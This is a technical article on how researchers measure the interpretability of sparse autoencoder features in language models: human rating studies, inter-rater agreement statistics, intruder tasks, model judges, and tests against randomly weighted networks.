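The researchers compared the two designs on two language models, Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B. In each model they used the outputs of attention layers, the outputs of MLP layers (which contain the neurons), and the residual stream, which carries information from layer to layer.

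For Pythia-2.8B, five raters each judged one standard and one Gated feature at every combination of three sites and five layers, or 150 features in total. For Gemma-7B, seven raters did the same at four layers, with one rater doing a double share, or 192 features in total. The raters saw the features in random order, wrote an explanation if they could, and answered "Yes", "Maybe" or "No" to whether each feature was interpretable.

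The paper discloses one lapse in blinding. Because of a debugging issue, the raters judged the Gemma attention features separately and so knew which site they came from. This affected 64 of the 192 features but did not reveal which were Gated, so it is unlikely to have favoured either design.

The researchers coded "No" as 0, "Maybe" as 1 and "Yes" as 2. They paired each Gated feature with a standard one from the same model, layer and site that the same person had rated, which gave 171 pairs. A strict rater lowers both scores in a pair, so subtracting one from the other removes the effect of strictness. It also removes the effect of anything that makes a whole layer hard to interpret.

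They tested the differences with the Wilcoxon–Pratt signed-rank test for paired data. Suppose there are only six pairs, and the Gated score minus the standard score is 0, 0, +1, +1, −1 and +2. The test first ranks the differences by size, ignoring their signs. The zeros take ranks 1 and 2, the three one-point differences share ranks 3 to 5 and so each get the average, 4, and the two-point difference gets 6. The test then drops the zeros and adds up the ranks on each side, which gives 4 + 4 + 6 = 14 in favour of Gated and 4 in favour of standard.

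If the designs were equally interpretable, each of the four remaining differences would be as likely to be negative as positive. There are 16 possible combinations of signs, and four of them give Gated a total of at least 14. The p-value is therefore 4/16, or 0.25, so six pairs like these would be very weak evidence that the designs differ. The test uses only the order of the differences, so it doesn't assume that scores follow a bell curve, which they can't on a three-point scale.

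| Pairs compared | Mean difference (Gated minus standard) | 90% interval | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.13 | 0 to 0.26 | .060 |
| Pythia-2.8B | not reported | −0.07 to 0.33 | .15 |
| Gemma-7B | not reported | −0.04 to 0.29 | .13 |
| MLP outputs | 0.40 | 0.18 to 0.63 | .003 |
| Attention outputs | 0.05 | −0.16 to 0.26 | .47 |
| Residual stream | −0.07 | −0.28 to 0.12 | .59 |

A mean difference of 0.13 is equivalent to 13 in every 100 features moving up one step, for example from "Maybe" to "Yes". If Gated features were no more interpretable, a result at least this favourable to them would occur about 6% of the time. The test was one-sided, so it could detect only an advantage for Gated SAEs. A two-sided test would have given a p-value of roughly .12.

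The researchers concluded that Gated features were at least comparable to standard ones but not definitely better. This is fair, since the interval runs from no difference to a moderate advantage. The evidence for an advantage is stronger for MLP outputs, where the p-value is .009 even after multiplying by three to account for the three sites. But a test of whether the advantage varied between sites was borderline (p = .047), and the design did not single out MLP outputs beforehand. A new study of that site alone would be the best way to check the result.

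### JumpReLU SAEs: a larger study with less analysis

The second study, by Rajamanoharan and colleagues, compared three SAE designs on a newer model, Gemma 2 9B. JumpReLU SAEs use a learned threshold, TopK SAEs keep only a fixed number of the largest activations, and Gated SAEs were the older alternative. The researchers used 81 SAEs, covering every combination of the three designs with three sites, three layers and three levels of sparsity, which averaged about 20, 75 and 150 active features per token.

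Five raters each judged one feature from every SAE in random order, giving 405 ratings, or 135 per design. All the SAEs had about 131,000 features, so raters could not have inferred the design from feature numbers. The three designs received similar shares of "Yes", "Maybe" and "No" ratings, and the researchers concluded that the designs' features were similarly interpretable.

The confidence intervals for each share assume that the 405 ratings were independent, although only five people gave them. This makes the interval for the overall share of interpretable features too narrow, because another five raters might have been stricter. It probably makes the intervals a little too wide for comparing the designs, because every rater judged the same number of features from each design. The study could have made use of this balance by analysing the ratings in matched sets, as the Gated study did.

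### Why similar ratings don't show that SAEs are equal

A study can fail to find a real difference between designs because it has too few ratings. If half the features of each design are interpretable, 135 ratings per design give a 95% confidence interval of about plus or minus 12 percentage points for the difference, so a true difference of ten points could easily go undetected.

To show that two SAEs are practically equal, researchers should decide in advance how big a difference would matter, then check that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that limit. With a limit of five percentage points and half of the features interpretable, they would need to rate about 1,700 features from each SAE to have an 80% chance of showing this, even if the SAEs were exactly equal.

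Random rating errors make SAEs look more alike than they are. Suppose 80% of one SAE's features are interpretable and 70% of another's, and raters misjudge a random 20% of each SAE's features. They will rate 68% and 62% as interpretable, so the ten-point difference shrinks to six. A finding that two SAEs are similarly interpretable is therefore hard to assess without knowing how reliable the raters are.

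Neither Google DeepMind study measured whether raters agreed about the same feature, because only one person rated each feature. A "No" could therefore reflect either the feature or the rater. In an appendix, the Gated SAE study compared the raters' overall answers and found weak evidence that they differed (p = .03 for Gemma-7B and .13 for Pythia-2.8B). The researchers took this as a sign that the labels were still partly subjective. But a difference between averages shows only that some raters were stricter. Two raters could each say "Yes" to 70% of features and still disagree about which ones.

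Kissane and colleagues had two raters but reported their verdicts jointly, so their results also don't show how often the raters agreed independently. Raters can discuss difficult features and agree on a final verdict, as long as each first records an independent one.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of inter-rater reliability is the share of features on which two raters agree. It can be misleading, because raters who say "Yes" to nearly everything will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

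$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here *P_o* is the observed agreement and *P_e* is the agreement expected if the raters' answers were unrelated. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two raters judge 100 features. They both say "Yes" to 85 and both say "No" to 5. They disagree on the other 10, with each rater saying "Yes" to 5 of them. They therefore agree on 90% of the features. But each says "Yes" to 90 features, so by chance they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44.

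| Both "Yes" | Both "No" | Split | Agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 45 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 85 | 5 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| 90 | 0 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.905 | −0.05 |

Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, use the last two rows to illustrate a well-known paradox in which kappa falls as one answer becomes more common, even though agreement stays at 90%. They recommend the B-statistic instead of kappa. It is 0.88 for the middle row and about 0.90 for the last.

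The low kappas are informative for feature ratings. In the middle row, only 10 of the raters' 20 "No" verdicts were for features that both rejected, so when one rater says "No", the other agrees half the time. In the last row, they never agree that a feature is uninterpretable, yet the B-statistic is higher. Both raters give almost the same share of interpretable features, so their disagreement may not matter to a researcher who only wants that figure, but someone who wants to find and remove the bad features can't rely on either rater. The best solution is to publish the full table of counts, from which readers can calculate any of these measures.

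When there are more than two raters or categories, *Measuring agreement among several raters* advises calculating kappa for each category as well as overall, because poor agreement on one category can otherwise go unnoticed.

On an ordered scale, some disagreements are worse than others. Weighted kappa accounts for this, most often by counting each disagreement in proportion to the square of the difference between the two ratings, so a 5 against a 4 counts as 1 and a 5 against a 1 counts as 16.

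Suppose two raters each answer "Yes" to 45 features, "Maybe" to 30 and "No" to 25, and agree on 80 of the 100. Ordinary kappa is 0.69 however they disagree on the other 20. Weighted kappa, with quadratic weights, is 0.85 if those disagreements are all one step apart, such as "Yes" against "Maybe", but 0.39 if they are all "Yes" against "No". Disagreements between "Yes" and "No" probably mean that the raters saw different patterns or understood the question differently, and clearer wording for "Maybe" won't help.

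### Two independent raters

*From Input to Output*, published in September 2026, is one of the few SAE studies to report such figures. Its AI agent describes what a feature responds to, what it promotes and how the two are linked, and a language model scores the link from 1 to 5. Two researchers with SAE experience rated 40 of the features without seeing the system's scores or each other's answers.

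| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Plausibility of the link, 1 to 5: weighted kappa between raters | 0.841 |
| Plausibility of at least 4: agreement between raters | 92.5% |
| Plausibility of at least 4: kappa between raters | 0.826 |
| Type of link (same, related or none): kappa between raters | 0.576 |
| System's score and each rater's: rank correlation | 0.809 and 0.777 |
| Score of at least 4: agreement between system and each rater | 95.0% and 92.5% |

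The system agreed with each rater about as often as the raters agreed with each other, so it could reasonably serve as a third rater on this task. But with 40 features, the 95% interval for 92.5% agreement is about 80% to 98%.

The researchers deliberately included features with low, middle and high system scores. This probably raised kappa, which is higher for a varied sample than for one in which most features are alike. If the raters had agreed equally often on a sample in which 90% of features passed, kappa would have been about 0.58 instead of 0.826.

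The raters also judged interpretations that the system had already written. In most of the studies described here, raters have to form their own interpretation from the examples, and two people can easily form different ones. The figures are therefore good evidence that trained people can agree on whether a given interpretation is plausible, but they don't show that two people reading the same dashboard would agree on whether a feature is interpretable.

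### How many features

Even perfectly reliable raters can give a misleading result if they see too few features. If they find 24 of 30 random features interpretable, the estimate is 80%, but the 95% interval runs from about 63% to 90%. (The more cautious method used for Kissane and colleagues' results gives 61% to 92%.)

| Features rated | Rated interpretable | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 24 | 63–90% |
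| 100 | 80 | 71–87% |
| 400 | 320 | 76–84% |

Halving the width of the confidence interval takes about four times as many features. Comparing two SAEs takes even more, because both estimates are uncertain. If 80% of one SAE's features are interpretable and 70% of the other's are, researchers need about 290 features from each SAE for an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a two-sided test. Pairing features by rater and layer reduces this number somewhat if some raters are much stricter than others or some layers are much harder to interpret.

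### More features or more raters

With a fixed budget, each extra rating can go to a new feature or to one already rated. Studies of other kinds of human evaluation have had conflicting results on which is better. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating *n* documents once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that collecting as many as 100 responses per item could make results more reproducible than collecting fewer responses per item on more items.

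The number of raters needed per feature depends partly on what the researchers want to measure. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, simulated comparisons of AI models using existing ratings of conversations and comments. On two of their three datasets, measures that compare the whole spread of people's answers to each item worked best with 40 to 100 raters per item. Some measures based on the most common answer needed only one rater per item, though this varied between datasets. Most SAE studies estimate an average over features, and for that, rating more features usually helps more than adding raters per feature.

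For an average, a simple model shows the trade-off. Suppose each rating is the sum of how interpretable the feature is, how lenient the rater is, and a remainder that covers carelessness and the rater's particular reaction to that feature. If *R* raters give *N* features *K* ratings each and share the work equally, the variance of the average is

$$\frac{\sigma_f^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_r^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{NK}$$

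where the three σ² terms are the variances due to features, raters and the remainder. Suppose features account for 50% of the variance in single ratings, raters for 10% and the remainder for 40%. The table shows four ways to spend 150 ratings, with the standard error as a fraction of the standard deviation of a single rating.

| Design | Features | Standard error | Can it measure agreement? |
|---|---|---|---|
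| One rater judges everything | 150 | 0.33 | No |
| Five raters judge 30 different features each | 150 | 0.16 | No |
| Five raters all judge the same features | 30 | 0.20 | Yes |
| Five raters share 20 features and judge 10 others each | 70 | 0.18 | Yes |

A single rater is by far the worst choice, because that person's leniency affects every score and rating more features does not average it out. Dividing the features among five raters gives the most precise average. The mixed design is almost as precise and also measures agreement, so it is a good default for a study of one SAE.

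Differences in raters' leniency mostly cancel in a comparison of two SAEs if every rater judges both. With 75 ratings per SAE, the standard error of the difference is 0.15 if 75 features are each rated once, and 0.28 if five people rate the same 15 features. The Google DeepMind studies were therefore right to use most of their ratings on new features. Having every rater also rate the same 20 additional features would have shown how reliable the ratings were.

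More raters per feature are worth the cost when the verdict on each feature matters, for example when engineers are choosing which features to use in a monitor. If any two raters' scores correlate at 0.5, the average of five raters' scores has a reliability of about 0.83.

In a fully crossed design, every rater judges every feature, which makes it possible to separate differences between features from differences between raters. Suppose one rater gives three features scores of 5, 4 and 2, and another gives them 4, 3 and 1. The second rater is consistently one point stricter, but both rank the features in the same order. If the second rater had instead given 2, 5 and 1, the average would still be one point lower, but the raters would disagree about which feature was best. If each rater had judged a different set of three features, nobody could tell whether the second rater's scores were lower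 because of the rater or because the features were worse.

Researchers can also have raters score a few features twice, some days apart, to tell carelessness from a difference of opinion. A rater who gives the same unusual score both times probably interprets the feature differently from the other raters.

The analysis also has to account for who gave each rating. In one of Pandita and colleagues' simulations, with 5,000 ratings, the p-value was .019 when they ignored that the same people had rated many items and .045 when they accounted for this. For a set of online comments that people had rated in batches of 20, accounting for this raised the number of ratings needed for several measures from 500 to 2,500. Readers can make this correction themselves only if the published data include every individual rating with an anonymous rater ID.

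## Checking ratings against tasks with right answers and against model judges

A rater's opinion that a feature is interpretable can be wrong even if another rater agrees, because both may have imagined the same pattern. Researchers can test the opinion by showing the rater new passages, asking which ones make the feature fire, and checking the answers against the SAE's activations. The rater will usually be right if the pattern is real, but will do no better than chance if they imagined it.

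### From topic models to SAE features

Researchers used tasks like this long before SAEs. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trace their version to a 2009 study by Chang and colleagues of topic models, which group the words in a collection of documents into topics. Participants saw several words from one topic and one word that did not belong, called the intruder, and had to find it. The intruder is easy to find in "goalkeeper, penalty, oven, striker, referee", but if a topic has no theme, people can only guess. SPINE (2018) used the same test on sparse word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers that are mostly zero.

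For image models, Borowski and colleagues in 2020 and Zimmermann and colleagues in 2023 used a forced-choice task in which participants saw two images and had to say which one strongly activated a unit of the model. Someone guessing is right half the time in this task but only a fifth of the time in an intruder task with five items, so the intruder task needs fewer trials to tell understanding from luck.

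Paulo and Belrose of EleutherAI adapted the intruder task to SAE features. They count a feature as interpretable if a person can grasp its meaning intuitively and so tell examples that activate it from others, even if they can't put that meaning into words. The ICLR 2026 version has a slightly different title, *Evaluating SAE interpretability without generating explanations*.

The study used SAEs trained on four layers of SmolLM2 135M, a small language model. Each trial has five passages of 32 tokens. Four of them activate the feature being tested, all within the same decile of its activations. The fifth, the intruder, activates other features but not this one. The tokens that activate the feature are highlighted. About as many random tokens are highlighted in the intruder, because it would otherwise be the only passage without highlights.

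The human participants were the authors. They mixed the features so that they seldom saw the same one several times in a row, and they did not see which decile the passages came from. The mixing matters because a person who has worked out what a feature responds to can use that knowledge the next time it appears, whereas a model judge has no memory of earlier trials.

Across 56 features, the participants found the intruder 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In the highest deciles they found it 78% of the time. A third of the features scored above 80%, and one in seven below 30%. Each decile contains the same number of firings, so the 65% describes a typical firing, which is usually weak, and not just the feature's best examples.

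Authors can't favour their own features as easily in this task as in a rating study, because each trial has a right answer. But these authors knew how the trials worked and had a lot of experience with SAE features, so newcomers might well score lower than 65%.

### How much of a score is luck

Most features had only 10 to 20 human trials, and some had eight. Someone who guesses on ten trials will get four or more right about 12% of the time, so a score of 40%, twice the chance rate, is weak evidence that a given feature has a pattern. With 20 trials, a guesser will score at least 40% about 3% of the time.

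Luck also affects the scores of good features. If a participant can find the intruder for a feature 65% of the time, the standard error of the score is 15 percentage points with ten trials and 11 with twenty. The average over all 56 features has a standard error of roughly four points, so the study is better evidence about these SAEs as a whole than about any one feature.

Researchers need more trials to judge each feature individually. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a study of a protein-structure model, used the same five-item task with 24 to 54 trials per feature. It counted a feature as interpretable if the score was at least 50%. Even with 24 trials, a guesser would score that high at most once in a thousand attempts. Of the 141 features, 61 passed a weaker test that a guesser would pass up to 5% of the time. About seven would be expected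 to pass that test even if none of the features had a pattern.

Paulo and Belrose also gave the task to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, with 50 trials per feature. The rank correlation between its scores and the human scores was 0.85, which is close to the highest value one could expect from such noisy scores. If true accuracy varies across features with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, which roughly fits the reported results, then even a person with 15 trials per feature and a model with 50 who were equally accurate on every feature would have scores that correlate at only about 0.90.

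On a smaller set of 40 features, with three to five trials each, two people's scores had a correlation of 0.87. By the same calculation, luck alone would have limited the correlation to about 0.6 if they had seen different trials. Either these 40 features varied much more than the others or, more likely, both people saw the same trials, which the paper does not specify. If they did, the 0.87 shows that they found the same trials easy, but not that a feature would get a similar score on new trials. Claude's scores on this set had correlations of 0.86 with one person's and 0.69 with the other's.

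### What intruder accuracy measures

The intruder task measures internal consistency without requiring raters to interpret the feature. It therefore suits the invented conversation feature, whose examples are clearly alike but hard to describe. A rater who left the description box empty could still find the intruder nearly every time.

For other features, the accuracy is harder to interpret. The table shows what an attentive participant would score on four invented features.

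| Feature | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|
| One clear pattern in every example | about 100% |
| Two clear, unrelated meanings, equally common | 75% |
| Deadlines in 60% of examples, nothing recognisable in the rest | 45% |
| No pattern | 20% |

The feature with two meanings scores surprisingly well. Suppose it fires on academic citations and on Korean text. If a trial contains two examples of each, the participant can find the intruder because it is the only passage unlike any other. The intruder is just as easy to find if all four examples have the same meaning. But if they split three to one, the participant has to guess between the odd example and the intruder. These splits make up half of all trials, so the expected accuracy is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 75%. That is higher than the average in Paulo and Belrose's study, although the feature is clearly polysemantic.

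The deadline feature's score is lower than the share of its examples that fit. When a trial has three passages about deadlines, the participant has to guess between the other two. When it has two, the participant has to guess among the other three. With one or none, there is no pattern to use. A score of 45% therefore doesn't mean that 45% of the examples fit an interpretation.

Intruder accuracy is also a weak measure of specificity. A random passage is seldom about law, so a participant who has noticed only that the other four are about law will spot it as easily as one who has noticed the deadlines. Highlighting can make the task even easier. If a feature fires on a certain kind of noun, the random highlights in the intruder will often fall on a comma or on "of", and the participant can find it by noticing only that the other highlights are on nouns. Researchers could test specificity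 by choosing intruders that resemble the firing examples, such as a passage from a contract with no deadline in it, and by highlighting the same kind of word.

Paulo and Belrose used a variant of the task to see whether weak and strong firings look alike. All five passages made the feature fire, but one came from a different decile of firing strength. If meaning did not depend on strength, a judge would find the odd one out 20% of the time. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B found it 51% of the time when one passage from the lowest decile was mixed with four from the highest. When a strong example was among weak ones, its accuracy could fall to about 13%, below chance. The model may have been picking the passage with the least clear pattern, which would seldom be the strong one. Paulo and Belrose concluded that most of the features could not be both monosemantic and simply on or off.

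Even so, weak firings carried some meaning. Accuracy in the original task was lower for them but well above chance, and it stayed above 75% in the lowest deciles for the most interpretable group of features. This is better evidence about weak firings than most rating studies offer, since they often leave weak firings out.

### Testing the written interpretation

A test of explainability has to include the feature's written description. Researchers usually give someone the description and see whether it helps them predict where the feature fires. *SAEExplainer* does this with a two-way choice between similar passages.

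The researchers compared five sources of descriptions. They hid each description's source, the feature's number and the correct answers, and they shuffled the features, the questions and the two passages. The last column of the table gives scores corrected for guessing, assuming that annotators either knew the answer or picked at random.

| Source of the description | Mean correct out of 50 | Known, after correction |
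|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia's default, by GPT-4o-mini | 31.00 | 24% |
| Activation Oracles, models trained to answer questions about activations | 31.67 | 27% |
| GPT-5, through Neuronpedia | 37.33 | 49% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, through Neuronpedia | 40.67 | 63% |
| The paper's own method | 43.67 | 75% |

With the default descriptions, annotators could tell which passage to choose only about a quarter of the time. These descriptions may still help distinguish a feature from unrelated ones, since the test deliberately used passages with similar meanings. The large gap between the default descriptions and the best ones is unlikely to be due to chance. The gap between the top two methods is less certain, because a difference that large would occur by chance about 15% of the time even if all 150 judgments per method were independent.

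*C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes a user study in which three annotators described 30 features and used their descriptions to predict where the features would fire. GPT-5-mini made the same predictions from model-written descriptions. On average, 97.3% of an annotator's predictions matched the model's, and all three annotators were within one percentage point of that average. The correlation between an annotator's feature scores and the model's varied much more, from 0.63 to 0.86, with an average of 0.74.

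The annotators and the model gave the same answer 97.3% of the time, but their scores correlate at only 0.74. The first figure measures agreement on individual passages, while the second compares scores for whole features. Each annotator made 450 predictions, so on average about 12 of them differed from the model's. A feature's score is the share of its 15 predictions that are right, so a single disagreement shifts one judge's score relative to the other's by 1/15, or about 0.07.

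That is a big shift if the features all have similar scores, as these probably did. In the user study from the paper's main evaluation, both kinds of SAE averaged about 0.92, or roughly 14 passages out of 15. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.06 and disagreements are equally likely to favour either judge, a 97.3% match gives a correlation of about 0.75. With a standard deviation of 0.25, the correlation would be about 0.99. The two reported figures are therefore compatible, and the lower one is mostly due to how little the features' scores differed.

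The match is also high because most of the passages were easy. In the paper's example, the feature fires on words for round shapes. Nine of the 15 passages contain no such words, and five mention something round or circular. Only one, about the eleventh "round" of a racing series, needs any thought. Anyone who reads the description will agree with the model about nearly all of these passages, whether or not they understand the feature in the same way.

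The paper doesn't report how often the annotators were right, but we can estimate it. Each prediction is either yes or no, so an annotator's accuracy can differ from the model's by no more than the share of predictions on which they disagree. If the model was right about 92% of the time on these 30 features, the annotators as a group were right between 89% and 95% of the time. This is good evidence that people's descriptions also applied to new passages, at least when most of the non-firing passages were unrelated to the feature.

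The model's scores are a reasonable substitute for human scores for estimating an SAE's average on this task. They are less suitable for ranking individual features, because a difference of one passage could reverse the order of two features.

Right answers can also come from existing human labels on the data. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, matched features of image SAEs to annotated concepts, then tested the matches on pairs of synthetic images that differ in exactly one attribute. If a feature matches "red wing", for example, changing only the wing's colour should change its activation. They found that making an SAE larger could weaken the match between features and concepts. The method needs no new raters, but it covers only annotated concepts, so a clear feature for something else would look like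 a failure.

### Giving the rubric to a language model

All of these tasks take many human judgments, so researchers often have a model score features on a rubric instead. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's most capable model, rate from 0 to 3 how well a feature's description fitted the text that activated it. It rated roughly 1,000 activations for each of four features, including a Golden Gate Bridge feature, which was enough for the researchers to plot the ratings across the whole activation range.

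The researchers checked some of the model judge's ratings by hand but gave no agreement figure. They had chosen the four features for their straightforward interpretations, partly to make the automated ratings more reliable. When they applied the same rubric to random features and neurons, the judge rated the features as significantly more specific than the neurons. Hand checks on four easy features are weak evidence that the judge handled these harder cases well.

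Two later studies compared a model judge with people more systematically. Both used OpenAI's GPT-4o with Anthropic's five-level consistency scale, and both gave people the same examples and instructions as the model. *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ratings of 100 features from RouteSAE, a design that chooses which layer to read for each token. GPT-4o and the human annotators put nearly identical shares of features into three categories (low-level, high-level and undiscernible), and most of their consistency scores differed by less than two points. A difference of less than two points is a lenient standard on a five-point scale, since a judge who gave every feature a 4 would meet it whenever the other score was 3, 4 or 5.

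*ScopeSAE* (Zeng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for picking the layer that matters most for predicting the next token. The paper compares GPT-4o's scores with human scores on 100 features. The two scores were identical for 91% of the features, one point apart for 7% and two points apart for 2%.

Some of this agreement would occur by chance, because most features got high scores. At the study's main setting, the four SAEs it lists had average scores between 4.15 and 4.44. If 60% of features got a 5, 25% a 4, 10% a 3 and 5% a 2, two judges scoring at random in those proportions would agree 43.5% of the time. Cohen's kappa would then be 0.84, which is still high. The paper doesn't report the distribution of scores in the check, so the true kappa could be somewhat higher or lower.

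The study's evidence about the type of feature is much weaker, because it compares only the totals.

| What mainly triggers the feature | Human annotators | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| One word or a family of related words | 31% | 33% |
| A concept expressed by different words | 42% | 38% |
| A role in the context, such as contrast | 8% | 6% |
| Punctuation, fragments or noise | 19% | 23% |

People and GPT-4o put similar numbers of features in each category, but these totals don't show whether they put the same features there. If the labels were unrelated, they would match for about 31% of features, while the totals allow matches for up to 94%. The comparison of categories in the RouteSAE study has the same problem.

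Neither study reports how many annotators took part or how well they agreed with one another, so readers can't tell whether the model disagrees with people more than people disagree among themselves. *From Input to Output* could make this comparison because it used two independent raters.

The scores also leave out many features, because both studies kept only those with an activation above 15 in at least four contexts. In the ScopeSAE study, 5,319 of ScopeSAE's 16,384 features (about 32%) met this standard, as did 2,916 of the 16,384 features (about 18%) in a standard TopK SAE. A high average score therefore shows only that features with several strong activations tend to have clear patterns.

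### How stable the scores are

Both studies trained RouteSAE and TopK SAEs on the same language model and had GPT-4o score 100 features from each. Shi and colleagues found that RouteSAE scored above 4.4 at every level of sparsity, while TopK fell from just over 4.0 to about 3.7 as more features were active at once. When Zeng and colleagues repeated the comparison at a middle level of sparsity, RouteSAE's advantage was much smaller, with a score of 4.25 compared with 4.15 for TopK.

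The judge may not be the only reason. Zeng and colleagues' RouteSAE used the same layer for 99.4% of tokens, whereas the original spread tokens more widely across layers, so the two SAEs were quite different. The prompts also differed, and each average came from a random sample of 100 features. With the spread of scores assumed above, the standard error of a difference between two such averages is about 0.12. ScopeSAE's lead of 0.19 over RouteSAE is only about one and a half times that, although ScopeSAE led at every level of sparsity tested.

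*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, by van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, provides more direct evidence that the set-up affects model judges' scores. They varied the method in four ways, using four kinds of automated score and two language models. They concluded that the scores do not reliably reflect stable properties of the features, and that choices about the method account for most of the variation. A score from one paper is therefore a poor benchmark for an SAE in another, even if both use the same rubric. Researchers should score all the SAEs they want to compare in a single run, with the same judge, prompt and way of choosing examples.

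### Agreement and shared mistakes

High agreement between people and a model judge shows that the model can stand in for people on similar features, but not that either is right. Both read the same highlighted passages under the same rubric, so the same things may well mislead them. A person and a model shown the questions about song meanings from the BERT study would probably both give the neuron a 5, even though it responded to something else in a different corpus.

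Suppose 70% of an SAE's features have a real pattern, and a third of the others have examples that look alike by coincidence. If a person and a model judge both accept every apparent pattern, they will agree on every feature, and both will report that 80% are interpretable. Having more people check the model wouldn't reveal the mistake, but decoys would, because researchers know that decoys contain no real pattern.

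Tasks with right answers are less vulnerable to errors that judges share. If two judges see the same false pattern in an intruder trial, they will tend to pick the wrong passage and both score badly. They can still share an unwanted shortcut, such as recognising random highlights. A high score therefore shows that they found a real difference between the passages, but not necessarily the one researchers care about.

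Paulo and Belrose's results suggest that models and people find the same features easy. In a comparison with 100 trials per feature for each model, Claude's scores correlated at 0.84 with the human scores and at 0.87 to 0.91 with those of the three other larger models. The smaller number of human trials would account for much of that gap. After a rough correction for noise, Claude agreed with the person about as closely as with the other models, so there is little sign that the models share a way of reading the examples that people don't.

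The study also compared human intruder accuracy with several automated scores for the same 56 features.

| Automated score | Correlation with human intruder accuracy |
|---|---|
| Finding the intruder | 0.84 |
| Judging from a description whether the highlighted token is one that fires ("fuzzing") | 0.69 |
| Judging from a description whether a passage contains any firing token ("detection") | 0.50 |
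| Comparing passages with a small embedding model, without a description | 0.48 |

The scores based on descriptions correlate less well with human intruder accuracy. One reason may be that a poor description can lower a good feature's score. These scores also depend on whether a feature can be put into words, so they might be more useful to someone who needs written labels.

A model's scores can also correlate well with human ratings and still be too low overall. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, found the intruder only 27% of the time, barely better than guessing, yet its scores had a correlation of 0.64 with the human ones. It could partly rank the features even though it missed most of their patterns. Even Claude mostly scored features lower than people did. A researcher who used either model to estimate the share of features people can interpret would get too low a figure unless they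 corrected for this.

Researchers who want to rely on a model judge should test it on the kind of features, examples and rubric they plan to use, including difficult features and decoys. They should have at least two people score the same features independently, and publish the full table of human and model scores. They can then run intruder trials with people on some of the features the judge scored 5. If people can't find the intruders, either the judge's scores reflect patterns that people don't see, or both people and the judge applied the rubric too generously.

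## What a high rating shows about the model

If several raters independently give a feature the same interpretation, find its examples consistent and pick out the intruder in nearly every trial, this is good evidence that people can recognise a pattern in the inputs that activate the feature. Researchers often want to conclude more, such as that the model learned the pattern or uses the feature when generating text.

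According to Bricken and colleagues, a set of features is useful for understanding a model if people can interpret both when each feature fires and how it affects later computation. The interpretation of when a feature fires should hold on passages written to test it, and the feature's effects should fit with when it fires. Together, the features should account for much of what the layer does. Ratings of activating examples are evidence only about when features fire, and raters seldom see such test passages.

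### Whether the model learned the pattern

An SAE breaks down activations that depend on the text as well as the model. Text has its own patterns, and some could appear in the activations of a network that has learned nothing. To test this, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in their one-layer model, which kept the weight values but destroyed their learned arrangement. They then trained an SAE on the shuffled model's activations.

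Many of the features from the shuffled model fired on a single token, such as "span", "file" or a full stop. Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of familiar contexts, such as computer code, and the researchers could not interpret these in a way that made much sense. They concluded that training gives a model's activity a richer structure than the text alone would. This is plausible, but they knew which features came from the shuffled model when they tried to interpret them.

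Single-token features are also very easy to rate. One that fires on every "span" and nothing else would get the highest rating for consistency. If enough of an SAE's features were like this, the SAE could get a high average rating even on a model that has learned nothing.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) made a much larger comparison in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using a language model as the judge. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and trained SAEs on five versions of each.

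| Version | What the researchers did |
|---|---|
| Trained | Left the model unchanged |
| Re-randomised, including embeddings | Replaced all the weights with random numbers, keeping each matrix's mean and variance |
| Re-randomised, excluding embeddings | Did the same but kept the trained input embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens) and output weights |
| Step 0 | Used the model as it was before training |
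| Control | Used the trained model but gave it random numbers in place of each token's embedding |

In the control, a word gets different random numbers each time it occurs, so there is no pattern for a feature to track, and a judge should do no better than chance.

For each SAE, Llama 3.1 70B wrote explanations of 100 random features, then used those explanations to judge which highlighted tokens really made the features fire. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored near chance. The randomised versions scored relatively worse in the smallest models. Heap and colleagues note that automated scores had also separated trained from random weights in Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model.

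A random network may produce interpretable features because it passes on the structure of its input. Write the input as *x* = *Dz*, where *z* lists how strongly each concept is present, with most entries zero, and each column of *D* is one concept's direction. Multiplying by any weight matrix *W* gives

$$Wx = (WD)z$$

The directions have changed, but the same few concepts are present, so an SAE may still find them. Real networks also contain non-linear steps. In small simulations, Heap and colleagues found signs that random networks can preserve this sparse structure and even add to it, but they leave open which of these two effects explains their main result.

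They did find a difference in how abstract the features were. For each feature, they added up the activation on each distinct token across its top examples and calculated the entropy:

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

Here *p_t* is the share of the activation that falls on token *t*. A feature that fires only on "span" has an entropy of 0, and one whose activation is spread equally over eight tokens has an entropy of 3. Entropy rose from earlier to later layers in the trained models, but in the randomised models it was usually lower and did not rise this way.

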